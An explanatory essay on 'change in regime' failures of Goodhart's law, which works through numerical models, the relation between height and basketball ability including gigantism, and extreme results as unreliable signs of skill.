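# When a metric stops tracking its goal at extreme values: change-in-regime failures

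## What a change in regime is, and what it is not

A change in regime is one way a metric can fail as a guide to its goal. Within the range of values that people have checked, the metric and the goal rise together. Beyond that range the relationship changes, and a higher measurement may bring no further gain or may bring a loss. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) named this failure and listed it among several ways a metric stops working once people use it to make choices. Some of the others look very similar.

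Suppose a person who wants to be healthier counts their steps. Health is the goal, written G, which no device measures directly. The step count is the proxy, or metric, written M, which stands in for the goal because a phone can measure it. If the person sketches ten possible daily routines and picks the one with the most steps, it probably includes a long walk before work and is probably a good choice. If a computer instead lists ten thousand routines, some of them very strange, the one with the most steps has the person pacing the hallway all night. A day has only 24 hours, so past some number of steps each extra thousand comes out of sleep. The rule for choosing is the same in both cases, but the selection pressure, which is how strongly one chooses for a high value of the proxy, is far higher when picking the best of 10,000 than the best of 10.

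Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives more pairs of this kind, such as test scores for education, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. He calls a proxy "locally valid" when, in some region around the starting state, raising the proxy also raises what people care about. Most proxies in use are presumably locally valid, since few people would adopt one that wasn't. The trouble comes when the proxy is pushed past the value at which the expected goal stops rising, which can be called the turning point.

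### Goodhart's law and Garrabrant's four mechanisms

The general observation predates the taxonomy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). Strathern's version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

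Neither sentence explains why the collapse happens. In December 2017 Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed that at least four separate mechanisms hide under the one name. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's notice of the later article with Manheim, restates them briefly:

- Regressional: whoever chooses a high proxy value also chooses a large gap between proxy and goal. Part of any very high score is lucky error.
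- Causal: somebody raises the proxy by a route that does not run through the goal. An umbrella is a good sign of rain, but carrying one around does not bring rain.
- Extremal: very high proxy values may come about only under conditions quite unlike the everyday ones in which people saw the proxy move with the goal.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own learn which proxy counts, and act on it. The stock story, which may not be true, has British officials in India paying for dead cobras and residents breeding cobras to collect the money.

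Garrabrant thought the adversarial mechanism was the main one behind Goodhart's original remark. Change in regime falls under the extremal mechanism, which can occur without an adversary.

Garrabrant's example of the extremal kind was sugar. Humans evolved to like it because, in an environment that had little of it, sugar went together with nutrition and survival. People then became very good at obtaining sugar, ate far too much of it and grew less healthy. A reader objected that the taste for sugar had correctly tracked calories, which were scarce, and that an ancestor who found a modern cake would have benefited from eating it. The reader thought the fault was having an unlimited liking for something that becomes harmful in large amounts. Garrabrant replied that this was what he meant. The liking formed when sugar levels were low, and it stopped working as a proxy because people pushed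 those levels high.

### Two extremal failures

Manheim and Garrabrant's joint paper divides the extremal mechanism in two. In their model, a decision-maker called the regulator faces a set of possible states of a system. The regulator cannot act on G directly, so it picks a threshold c and admits only states where M is at least c. Raising c adds selection pressure by shortening the list of admitted states, but does not change the states themselves.

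In the failure they call model insufficiency, one relation between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but somebody has described it with too simple a formula, perhaps because there were too few observations to find the true one or because a simple measure was more convenient. Suppose the true relation is G = M − 0.01M³, and people have only seen proxy values between 0 and 2. At M = 1 the goal is 0.99 and at M = 2 it is 1.92, so the straight line G = M fits well. Selection then moves to higher values, where the cubic term matters. The goal peaks at about 3.85 when M is near 5.8, and by M = 10 it is back at zero. In the paper's machine learning example, an analyst likewise fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and selection on the fitted formula moves toward the region where they are large.

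A change in regime is a different kind of error. The analyst may have learned the correct relation for the observed region and still go wrong, because the relation is different outside that region. The paper gives two possible causes. The measurement may be wrong, as when a wind-speed instrument reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Or the process that generates the values may differ between regions. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it.

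### What the formula gives

For change in regime Manheim and Garrabrant offer a simple model with a boundary at proxy value a:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a
G = M + y, where M > a

The paper does not define x and y. They are most naturally read as constants, in which case the model describes less than the text around it. One more unit of proxy brings one more unit of goal on either side of the boundary, and the only change at a is a jump of size y − x. If y is smaller than x, the goal drops at a and then climbs again at the old rate.

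With a = 10, x = 0 and y = −4, raising the proxy from 10 to 12 lowers the goal by 2 units. Raising it to 14 recovers the loss, and at 16 the goal is higher than at any point up to the boundary, so stronger selection fixes the problem. A lasting reversal requires the slope to change, and the simplest version is G = M up to a and G = 2a − M beyond it. The table compares the printed formula with that version and with one in which the goal stays at a beyond the boundary.

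| Proxy M | Printed formula (x = 0, y = −4) | Flattening (G = 10 beyond a) | Reversal (G = 20 − M beyond a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 14 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 16 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

The formula can be read more generously in two ways. If x and y are random errors, like the normal noise in the paper's model of the regressional effect, then the average and spread of the error can change at a, but the slope still does not. If y may depend on M, the formula also covers the reversal, since setting y = 2(a − M) turns the second line into G = 2a − M. But it then covers every other shape as well, so it is no longer very informative. The definition in words, a relation that is fundamentally different at extreme values, is the better guide to what the paper means.

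### Flattening, reversal and a falling correlation

The two right-hand columns of the table call for different responses. Under flattening, extra selection past the turning point only wastes effort, but under reversal it harms the goal and can undo everything the proxy had gained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make the same distinction: over-optimising a metric is useless under the "weak" law and harmful under the "strong" one.

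They also prove a case of exact flattening. The goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the proxy is the goal plus an independent, non-negative error. The error follows an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and each further unit of error is rarer by a constant factor. If the average error is 0.2, the expected goal is about 0.34 at a proxy of 0.5 and about 0.81 at a proxy of 1, and it is still about 0.81 at proxies of 2 and 20. The goal cannot exceed 1, so any excess in the proxy above 1 must come from error. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that an error known to exceed 1 is as likely to exceed 1.2 as an error known to exceed 10 is to exceed 10.2. Above 1, a higher proxy therefore gives no further information about the goal.

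The correlation between a proxy and its goal can fall at high proxy values while the average goal keeps rising, and people easily mistake this for a falling goal. Suppose both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Among cases with a proxy above 1, roughly the top 16 per cent, the correlation is 0.51. Above 2 it is 0.41, and above 3 it is 0.33. The average goal in these groups rises from 1.22 to 1.90 to 2.63. The correlation falls because the remaining cases have nearly equal proxy values, while the other influences on the goal vary as much as before.

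Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when goal and error are normally distributed and the error varies less than the goal, the correlation between metric and goal among cases above a threshold m shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m, while the expected goal keeps growing in proportion to m. The result holds even when the error and the goal depend on each other. They call this situation "benign", and the term fits because anyone who stopped selecting when the correlation dropped would give up real gains.

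The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* goes further and argues that the regressional effect is not an instance of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top. The post grants that the correlation coefficient usually falls over a narrow range, but suggests that Garrabrant probably didn't have that in mind. It would reserve the name for failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure brings. That seems a fair objection to the word "collapse", but it matters little to the taxonomy, since someone still has to separate the harmless effect from the harmful ones, whatever it is called.

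### Garrabrant's bounded example in numbers

Garrabrant gave one abstract example in which the same normal distribution does produce a reversal. It starts with a correlated proxy M and goal G, then rules out every point outside a large circle, so that M² + G² cannot exceed some limit. Near the centre, few points lie close to the circle, so the correlation determines what goal value to expect from a high proxy value. As the proxy approaches its maximum, the circle confines the goal to a shrinking range around zero, and at the maximum the goal must be zero.

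He gave no figures. Let the correlation be 0.8 again and the radius 5. Without the circle, the goal at a proxy value of m averages 0.8m and scatters around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6. The circle removes every goal value above √(25 − m²). That pulls the average down to

0.8m − 0.6 · φ(z)/Φ(z), with z = (√(25 − m²) − 0.8m)/0.6,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the share of its area to the left of z. (The lower edge of the circle matters only when m is almost exactly 5.)

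| Proxy value | Expected goal, no limit | Expected goal inside the circle | Draws from the uncut distribution above this proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.39 | 1 in 740 |
| 3.7 | 2.96 | 2.71 | 1 in 9,300 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 2.59 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 1.98 | 1 in 290,000 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0 | 1 in 3.5 million |

The circle has almost no effect on the expected goal up to a proxy value of 3. The expected goal peaks at a proxy value of about 3.7 and then falls, slowly at first and steeply towards the end.

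Mild selection rarely gets that far. The best of 10 draws has a proxy of about 1.5 on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Only one draw in 9,300 from the uncut distribution exceeds 3.7, and slightly more than half of those fall outside the circle, which leaves about one in 19,000. The best of 1,000 permitted draws therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of landing past the turning point, and the best of 10,000 about a 40 per cent chance. Someone could pick the best of 100 many times, find each time that a higher proxy had brought a better goal, and see no sign of the circle. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, makes the general point that weak optimisation may not show the proxy breaking down at all, while strong optimisation can enter a very different domain with little or no warning.

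By the same numbers, however, blind sampling does limited harm. The best of a million permitted draws typically has a proxy of about 4.2, where the expected goal is 2.4. That is below the peak of 2.7 but still above the 2.0 expected from the best of 100. The expected goal does not fall back below 2 until the proxy exceeds roughly 4.5, which fewer than one permitted draw in 100 million reaches. A method that searches directly for high proxy values would get there much sooner.

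The example also shows why the plain words "flattening" and "reversal" are useful. In their prose, Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law strong whenever the expected goal decreases under optimisation, but their table of formal definitions also requires the goal to fall to its lowest possible value. Inside the circle the goal can be as low as −5, and stronger selection lowers its average only to 0, so this reversal counts as weak under the table's definition.

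Limits of this kind are common, although the circle is an arbitrary shape, and Neth gives an example with a clearer cause. Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, and the value of a state is x + y. Resources are finite, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can be negative. The proxy measures only happiness. At x = 3 and y = 3, the total is 6. If happiness then rises while beauty stays fixed, the total reaches about 6.6 at x of about 3.6, where the resources run out. Beyond that point, every further gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty. The total is back to 6 at x = 4, and it falls to about 4.25 when happiness reaches its maximum and beauty is 0.

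Neth also cautions that the starting point matters. At x = 2 and y = 2, the total is 4, so pushing the proxy to its maximum still leaves people slightly better off. Along the way, the total reaches 6 if they reduce beauty only when they have to, and then it falls. Someone who compares only the start with the finish would report a success and miss the decline.

### Telling a change in regime from its neighbours

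One can recognise the regressional effect by comparing the average goal at two extreme proxy values. If the average is better at the higher value, though not as good as the proxy suggested, lucky error explains the shortfall. The remedy is then to lower the estimate of the goal and keep choosing the highest proxy value. In the unlimited normal case, the expected goal rises from 2.96 at a proxy of 3.7 to 3.60 at 4.5. Inside the circle it falls from 2.71 to 1.98, and lowering the estimate would not make the highest proxy value the best choice. The two values have to be well chosen, because comparing 3 with 4 inside the circle would show a rise from 2.39 to 2.59 and miss the peak between them.

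Model insufficiency can produce a curve of the same shape, as in the cubic example, so behavior at the extremes does not distinguish it from a change in regime. The test is whether more and better data from the ordinary range would have revealed the turn. With G = M − 0.01M³, an analyst with enough careful readings between 0 and 2 can estimate the cubic term and infer that G peaks near M = 5.8. With G = M up to a and G = 2a − M beyond it, no amount of data from below a would reveal the turn.

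That test is harder to apply in practice than in theory. Inside the circle, the limit already lowers the expected goal at a proxy of 2, but only by about one part in a million. Only perfect data would show so small an effect, so in practice the analyst faces a change in regime. Another reader of Garrabrant's taxonomy made a similar point when he suggested calling the whole extremal group "nonlinear". He argued that people observe relations only near current values, where any smooth curve looks straight. Sugar is hard to classify for the same reason. The regime changes if large, steady doses set off processes in the body that small ones do not. But if one gently bending curve links sugar to health at every dose, the taste for sugar reflects too simple a formula.

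Causal failure goes away when one finds a world with a high proxy value instead of making one, and Garrabrant proposed this as the way to tell it from the other mechanisms. On days when many people happen to carry umbrellas, it does tend to rain. The relation holds at high values and breaks only when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. A change in regime remains even when nobody has pushed the proxy up, because draws near the edge of the circle still have a low goal value.

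People who push a proxy to new extremes often also change how it relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many in one area that they alter the wind. This failure is causal because the planner's action broke the relation the model relied on. But the paper also allows that a mistake about causes can come from a change in regime. If no extreme cases arose without intervention, there may be no way to test which kind of failure occurred.

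### The objection that extremal and regressional failures blur

Soon after the taxonomy appeared, a reader asked whether the extremal mechanism was just a special case of the regressional one. The question concerned Gregory Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015), which observes that extreme outliers on a predictor are seldom equally extreme on the outcome it predicts. Lewis illustrates this with a tilted oval of points in which the point furthest to the right is not the highest. The reader had imagined the extremal mechanism in almost exactly this way, but Garrabrant had classified Lewis's picture as regressional.

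He agreed in part, saying that nobody can separate the two completely because the regressional effect is always there. But if the circle is removed and the points are sampled from an unbounded normal distribution, the only problem is that the point with the highest proxy value is usually not the very best one. Choosing a higher proxy value still improves the expected result. Strong selection starts to work against the person using it only when the circle is in place.

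The figures from the bounded example support his claim, and the shortfall can be split into a part from the regressional effect and a part from the circle. At a proxy of 3, the expected goal falls short of the proxy by 0.61, of which the circle accounts for 0.01. At 3.7, the shortfall is 0.99, with 0.74 from the regressional effect and 0.25 from the circle. At 4.5, the regressional part has grown only to 0.90, while the circle contributes 1.62.

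His answer depends heavily on the normal distribution, though. The flattening that El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved requires only a goal with a ceiling and one kind of random error that stays the same throughout. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that heavy-tailed error, in which huge errors are not so rare, can make strong selection a bad idea even without a boundary between regimes. An example in MIRI's *Robust Delegation* goes further, although Demski and Garrabrant use it to make a different point. Let the goal follow a standard normal distribution, and let the proxy be the goal plus 10 or minus 10, with even odds. A proxy of −9 then almost certainly means a goal of 1, and a proxy of 9 almost certainly means a goal of −1. The higher proxy value goes with the lower goal value, even though the error follows a single rule everywhere and the regime never changes. Demski and Garrabrant treat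 this as a regressional problem, the kind that a proper estimate of the goal can fix, because an analyst who knows the rule can correct for it completely.

Neither a curve that rises and then falls nor a falling correlation is enough to prove a change in regime. The claim also needs a reason why high values come about differently from ordinary ones. Sometimes that reason is clear, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and studying ordinary tall men would not have shown what that disorder does to the body.

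## Height and basketball ability

The goal G here is basketball ability, and the proxy M is height. Within the range that includes nearly all men, taller men are better at basketball on average. This relation clearly no longer holds at 2.72 m (8 ft 11 in), the height of Robert Wadlow. There is little evidence about the heights in between, and people disagree about where the relation stops holding.

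### The ordinary range

David Epstein's book *The Sports Gene* gives the best-known estimate of the chance that an American man aged 20 to 40 is currently in the NBA, given his height. Epstein combined barefoot measurements of NBA players and of prospects at the league's pre-draft tests with population counts from the Census Bureau and height data from the Centers for Disease Control. A blog post, *The Vitruvian NBA Player* (2018), reprints the passage. Torre (2011) made the same kind of estimate for other heights in a Sports Illustrated article, *LARGER THAN REAL LIFE*.

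| Height | Chance of being in the NBA | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6'0" to 6'2" (183–188 cm) | 5 in a million | *The Vitruvian NBA Player* |
| 6'2" to 6'4" (188–193 cm) | 20 in a million | *The Vitruvian NBA Player* |
| 6'6" to 6'8" (198–203 cm) | 700 in a million | Torre |
| 6'10" to 7'0" (208–213 cm) | 32,000 in a million | *The Vitruvian NBA Player* |
| 7'0" (213 cm) or taller | 170,000 in a million | Torre |

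The chance rises 6,400-fold over the ten inches between the first row and the fourth, or about 2.4-fold per inch. The data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz gave a lower figure in an op-ed that the Star Tribune reprinted, estimating that each extra inch almost doubles the chance. In WBUR's *Can ZIP Codes Predict NBA Success?* (2013), he said this was true more or less throughout the height distribution.

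The bottom row is the least reliable, because nobody knows how many American men are seven feet tall. The CDC lists no percentile for that height, so Torre extended the curve of its data upward and estimated that there were fewer than 70 such men aged 20 to 40. Bleacher Report points out that this kind of estimate assumes heights follow a bell curve. It also depends heavily on the curve's width. FanSided's *Identifying NBA talent and why tall men can't dribble* (2017) uses percentiles from a CDC-based calculator that fit a normal curve with a mean of 176 cm and a standard deviation of 7.5 cm. That curve gives about 10 seven-footers among the 32 million American men aged 19 to 35, but by Torre's figures about 12 were playing in the NBA alone. A standard deviation of 8 cm gives about 48 seven-footers, and 9 cm gives about 530. Torre also reports that 5 per cent of American men are 6'3" or taller,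 which fits a standard deviation close to 9 cm. In that case, the 17 per cent in the table should be nearer 2 per cent.

The rise probably holds even on the widest curve, where men between 6'10" and 7'0" outnumber seven-footers about nine to one. FanSided counted 47 American players of roughly 6'10" and up, and if about 12 of them are true seven-footers, the ratio among players is only about three to one.

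A further weakness is that a place in the NBA depends on who takes up the sport as well as on ability, and scouts go to great lengths to find tall people. Mark Eaton, at 7'4", had given up basketball and was working as a car mechanic when a junior college coach spotted him at a tyre shop in 1977. The coach visited him 15 times before he agreed to play, and Eaton later won the NBA's Defensive Player of the Year award twice. A 6'3" mechanic with equal promise would presumably not have been recruited, so the table somewhat overstates the effect of height on ability.

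The last row also has no upper limit. It groups men of 7'0" with men of 7'7", and most of them are close to 7'0", so ability could fall steeply beyond 7'3" without much effect on the average.

### Height and performance inside the league

A weak or even negative relation between height and performance within the NBA is not good evidence that too much height does harm, because one should expect such a relation even if height helps everywhere. The same applies to tall NBA players being worse athletes, which Stephens-Davidowitz discusses in Skeptic's *What Determines Who Succeeds in the NBA?*

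An NFL comparison of the 2023–24 season found only seven NBA players, about 1 per cent, listed at under six feet. Those seven had to be exceptional in some other way to reach the league. A man of 6'10" could get in with less speed or a worse shot, so taller players in the NBA tend to be less skilled, even if height and skill are unrelated in the general population.

FanSided's article demonstrates this with a simulation. It gives 10,000 imaginary people independent random values for height, athleticism and skill, and keeps those with the highest totals. Among the people it keeps, height and skill are consistently negatively correlated. The effect grows if teams choose point guards mainly for skill and centres mainly for height.

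In a simpler version, ability is the sum of height and skill, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and the league admits the best one in a thousand. In the whole population, height has a correlation of 0.71 with ability and 0 with skill. Among those admitted, its correlation with ability drops to 0.25 and its correlation with skill to −0.87, even though an extra inch still adds the same amount to ability.

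In that version the relation between height and ability weakens but stays positive. It can turn negative if teams overrate height. Suppose they admit anyone for whom 1.5 times height plus skill is at least 5. A man with a height of 2 and a skill of 2 just gets in, as does one with a height of 3 and a skill of 0.5. Their abilities (height plus skill) are 4 and 3.5, so the taller man is the worse player. Teams should therefore give height less weight, but height still helps, since the taller man would be even worse if he were shorter and had the same skill.

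Data from an earlier stage of selection is less distorted. Stathole Sports' *History Reveals Optimal Height to Make the NBA* follows American college players since 1985 and finds that 42 of the 4,035 under six feet reached the NBA. That is about 1 per cent, compared with 3 per cent of all players in the top college division. College teams had already chosen these men, presumably because they were unusually good for their height, but the shorter ones still reached the NBA less often.

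### Robert Wadlow and the second population

Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses height and basketball to illustrate all four of his mechanisms. In the regressional version, height helps, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. In the causal version, someone takes up basketball to grow taller. In the adversarial version, aspiring players lie about their height.

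The relationship between height and basketball ability does not hold at extreme heights. A line fitted to the height and ability of ordinary men would predict that Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was the best player who ever lived. But he would have struggled to play at all, because he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

The cause of his height explains why the line fails. *Two cases of gigantism with divergent long-term outcomes* describes gigantism as the result of too much growth hormone before the growth plates in the bones have fused. Men of great height therefore come from two populations, one with ordinary growth and one with a growth disorder. Write p(h) for the share of men of height h who have the disorder, g₀(h) for the average ability of the unaffected men and g₁(h) for that of the affected. Then

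expected ability at height h = (1 − p(h)) · g₀(h) + p(h) · g₁(h).

The share p(h) depends on how common the disorder is overall, π, and on how common height h is within each population, f₁(h) for the affected and f₀(h) for everyone else:

p(h) / (1 − p(h)) = π · f₁(h) / ((1 − π) · f₀(h)).

*Epidemiology of disorders associated with tall stature in childhood* (Harju, Saari and colleagues, 2025) provides the value for π. It found four cases of pituitary gigantism among 1,144,503 children born in Finland, or 3.5 per million. *Pituitary gigantism* (Rojas García, Tovar Cortes and Florez Romero, 2019) reports an average height of 201 cm in six male patients. Six patients are too few to estimate the spread well, so the calculation assumes that affected men's heights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 12 cm. For ordinary men, it uses a mean of 176 cm and the three possible standard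 deviations from the seven-footer estimates.

| Height | Share with gigantism, ordinary SD 7.5 cm | SD 8 cm | SD 9 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2.2 m | 95 per cent | 71 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2.7 m | practically all | practically all | practically all |

At 2.7 m the odds favour the disorder by more than a billion to one in every column. The normal curve is not reliable that far out, but even an enormous error would not change the answer. At 2.2 m the probability of the disorder ranges from 10 to 95 per cent, and the right-hand column is probably the best guide. A standard deviation of 8 cm predicts about 0.05 American men aged 19 to 35 who reach 7'4", while 9 cm predicts about two. Eaton and Ralph Sampson, both 7'4", played in the NBA at the same time, and Torre does not name either among the players with gigantism.

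The prevalence figure is probably too low because Harju and colleagues followed children born from 1998 to 2017 only until the end of 2017. Most of them were then under 16, the average age at diagnosis in the Colombian series. Tripling the prevalence would triple the odds at every height. Lowering the assumed spread among affected men from 12 cm to 8 cm would cut the odds at 2.2 m by about two-thirds, so the two corrections would roughly cancel at that height.

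Gigantism is also only one of several disorders that make people tall. Harju and colleagues put the rate of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, at 1 in 5,202 boys, about 55 times the rate of gigantism. Including it would raise the shares at 2.0 m and 2.2 m. *The aetiology of extreme tall stature in a screened Finnish paediatric population* (Kärkinen, Sorakunnas and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 424 children at least three standard deviations above average height. Doctors had diagnosed a growth disorder in 14 per cent and found no cause in the rest. Many of the diagnoses were of early puberty and similar conditions, which speed up childhood growth but do not necessarily make adults tall. But the probability of a single-gene disorder rose with height, as the two-population account predicts.

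Gigantism matters more as selection for height becomes stronger. The tallest of 100 men has almost no chance of having gigantism, and the tallest of 10,000 has a chance of about 1 per cent. For the tallest of a million, the chance is between 20 and 45 per cent, depending on the spread of ordinary heights. Somebody who studied only men up to 2.0 m tall would not detect the problem, because even if every man with gigantism at that height had no basketball ability, average ability at 2.0 m would fall by less than 0.04 per cent.

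However, this account explains how men come to be 2.7 m tall, but not why they would play badly. Expected ability falls only if g₁(h) is low, and gigantism does not always prevent a man from playing. Torre lists several NBA players with the condition, including Gheorghe Muresan, who is 7'7" (2.31 m), and Pavel Podkolzin, a 7'5" first-round draft pick in 2004. They may be rare exceptions among affected men, but somewhere between Muresan's height and Wadlow's, either the disease or the height itself becomes disabling, and we cannot tell which from the mixture.

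### The costs of great height in healthy bodies

Height has drawbacks even without a disorder, and they increase gradually. If a body keeps its proportions as it gets taller, its weight grows with the cube of height, while the cross-section of a bone or tendon grows only with the square. The load per square centimetre therefore rises in proportion to height. It is 10 per cent higher at 2.2 m than at 2.0 m, and 36 per cent higher at 2.72 m.

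Walt Lowe, the Houston Rockets' team physician, told Torre that his main worry with a 7'6" man was stress fractures from stiff, high-arched feet. Foot trouble had just ended the season of his best-known patient, Yao Ming, who is that height.

Measured evidence is much weaker. Torre reported in 2011 that no academic study had looked closely at people of this height. He interviewed 15 retired seven-footers, and eleven ex-players in his survey had had a major knee, foot or back problem during or after their careers. That proportion is high, but he had no comparison group of shorter ex-players, and long careers in professional basketball are hard on anyone's knees. His article also contains contrary evidence, since three of the five men with the most NBA games at the time were seven-footers, led by Robert Parish with 1,611.

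Poorer coordination may be another disadvantage of extreme height. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, writes that very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones. He uses this to show that two traits can each correlate with basketball ability without correlating with each other. (He calls this a failure of correlation to be commutative, but the property that fails is transitivity.) The logic is sound, but his source for the claim about height is a poor fit, since it is a 2015 study by Li and colleagues of motor coordination in college students in a dancesport programme. Few such students are likely to be near seven feet tall, so a difference between shorter and taller dancers would be weak evidence about basketball centres. The impression that very tall people are clumsy may come partly from watching professional basketball, where the shorter players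 had to be unusually agile to get in.

### What the tallest players can show

Extremely tall players have had mixed success. Victor Wembanyama, listed at 7'4" (2.24 m), was the NBA's Rookie of the Year in 2024. Olivier Rioux, listed at 7'9" (2.36 m), joined the University of Florida's team in 2024 and sat out his first season. The Ringer (2018) profiles six extremely tall men who, since 2000, had failed or were struggling to reach the NBA. One of them, Sun Mingming, lacked the necessary strength, speed and stamina.

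Paul Sturgess, who is 7'8" and can hold the rim without jumping, got as far as the NBA's development league. His height still drew attention after it stopped getting him time on court. In WBUR's *World's Tallest Pro Player Is Hoping For A Shot* (2014), his team leaves him out of a game although he is fit to play, and children crowd around him afterwards for photographs. Sturgess said the team was getting publicity from him and giving him coaching in return.

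Wembanyama's success shows that a man of 2.24 m can move well enough for the NBA. It does not show how well the average man of that height would play, because the public would never have heard of Wembanyama if he had been average. The failures are also a selected group, since The Ringer looked for very tall men who had not succeeded. Estimating expected ability at 2.24 m would require information about every man of that height, including those who never tried basketball.

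### Where the curve turns

Everyone agrees that the relation between height and basketball ability has failed at 2.7 m, but there is disagreement about men of around 2.15 m, slightly over seven feet. The reader who wanted to call the extremal group "nonlinear" argued his case with made-up ability ratings of 0.8 at 170 cm, 1.0 at 180 cm, 1.2 at 190 cm and 1.5 at 200 cm. Each gain is at least as large as the one before, but the series doesn't show whether a man of 220 cm would rate 2.0 or 1.3. There are too few men that tall to estimate the next ratings.

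The published figures show no sign that the chance of being in the NBA stops rising with height before about seven feet. Above that height, even perfect counts would be hard to interpret, because a chance cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the chance were 17 per cent at seven feet and kept growing 2.4-fold per inch, it would reach 98 per cent at 7 feet 2 inches. It therefore has to level off soon after seven feet, whether or not ability does.

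Separating the two explanations would require comparing healthy men of, say, 2.10 m and 2.25 m. If the taller group played better and the overall average fell only because more men at 2.25 m had a disorder, that would be a change in regime. If ability also declined among the healthy men, a single smooth curve reflecting the extra load on feet and knees could explain the decline. That would be model insufficiency, and someone with good enough data on joints and movement in men below two metres might have predicted it. Both explanations could be true. There may be only a few dozen American men available to compare, and a good share of the healthy ones are already playing.

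Teams can look for the disorder directly without settling the question. According to Torre, college and professional teams screen very tall players for Marfan syndrome and gigantism, and a Marfan diagnosis ended the career of the 7'1" college player Clarence Holloway in 2008. The endocrinologist Shlomo Melmed recommends an evaluation for anyone who is seven feet tall. Screening can remove most of the risk that comes from the second population, but a healthy man of 2.2 m still puts 10 per cent more load on every square centimetre of his feet than a man of 2.0 m with the same proportions.

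## Outstanding results as a sign of skill

Here the goal G is skill and the proxy M is a result, such as a score, a sales figure or a chart position. Nobody can observe skill directly, so employers and investors look at results, and they usually assume that the best results come from the most skilled people. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) describes conditions in which that assumption fails. People whose results depend unusually heavily on luck form a second population at the extreme, as people with a growth disorder did in the height example.

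### The fifty-round game

Denrell and Liu's model is a game of 50 rounds, each of which a player wins or loses. Every player has a skill c, between 0 and 1, and a dependence w, also between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly one round affects the next:

chance of winning after a win = c(1 − w) + w
chance of winning after a loss = c(1 − w)

With w = 0, the rounds are independent and the player wins each with probability c. With w = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the player wins 95 per cent of the rounds that follow a win and only 5 per cent of those that follow a loss. A process like this, in which success makes further success more likely, is often called rich-get-richer. Someone judging the players sees their totals but not their values of c or w.

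Dependence does not change a player's expected total, which is 50c for any w. If the chance of winning the first round is c, the overall chance of winning the second is c[c(1 − w) + w] + (1 − c)c(1 − w), which simplifies to c, and the same holds for every later round. But dependence makes totals vary much more. For a player with c = 0.5, the standard deviation is 3.5 wins when w = 0 and 13.9 when w = 0.9.

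Dependence between rounds matters most for extreme totals. The chance of winning all 50 rounds is c[c(1 − w) + w]⁴⁹. An excellent player with c = 0.9 and no dependence (w = 0) wins all 50 in 0.5 per cent of games. A mediocre player with c = 0.5 and w = 0.9 does so in 4 per cent, about eight times as often.

According to a summary on the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the researchers simulated five million players and found that those just below the top were often more skilled than those at the very top. A smaller version shows why without a simulation. Suppose half the players have a skill of 0.5 and half have 0.6. In each half, w is 0 for 50 per cent of the players and 0.9 for the rest. The table gives the share of players with the higher skill at several totals, first for each value of w and then for everyone together.

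| Wins out of 50 | Share with skill 0.6, w = 0 only | Share with skill 0.6, w = 0.9 only | Share with skill 0.6, all players | Share of all players who have w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | 48% | 32% | 24% |
| 30 | 73% | 51% | 68% | 24% |
| 33 | 90% | 53% | 77% | 35% |
| 35 | 95% | 54% | 74% | 52% |
| 40 | 99% | 58% | 59% | 97% |
| 45 | over 99% | 61% | 61% | over 99% |
| 50 | over 99% | 67% | 67% | over 99% |

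The first two columns of shares rise with the number of wins, so if all players have the same dependence, strong or weak, the player with the most wins is the best choice. But the share for all players falls from 77 per cent at 33 wins to 59 per cent at 40, and expected skill falls from 0.577 to 0.559. Most players with 33 wins have w = 0, and for them such a high total is strong evidence of skill. Nearly all players with 40 wins have w = 0.9, and for them a high total is weak evidence of skill.

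Expected skill then recovers somewhat, because once everyone has the same dependence, more wins again indicate more skill. A perfect score is still no better evidence of skill than 30 wins. The recovery also depends on w having only one high value. If w is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of a perfect score becomes c(1 − c⁵⁰)/(50(1 − c)), which is 3 per cent for the more skilled players and 2 per cent for the others. Only 60 per cent of the perfect scorers then have the higher skill.

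### Steady and volatile people

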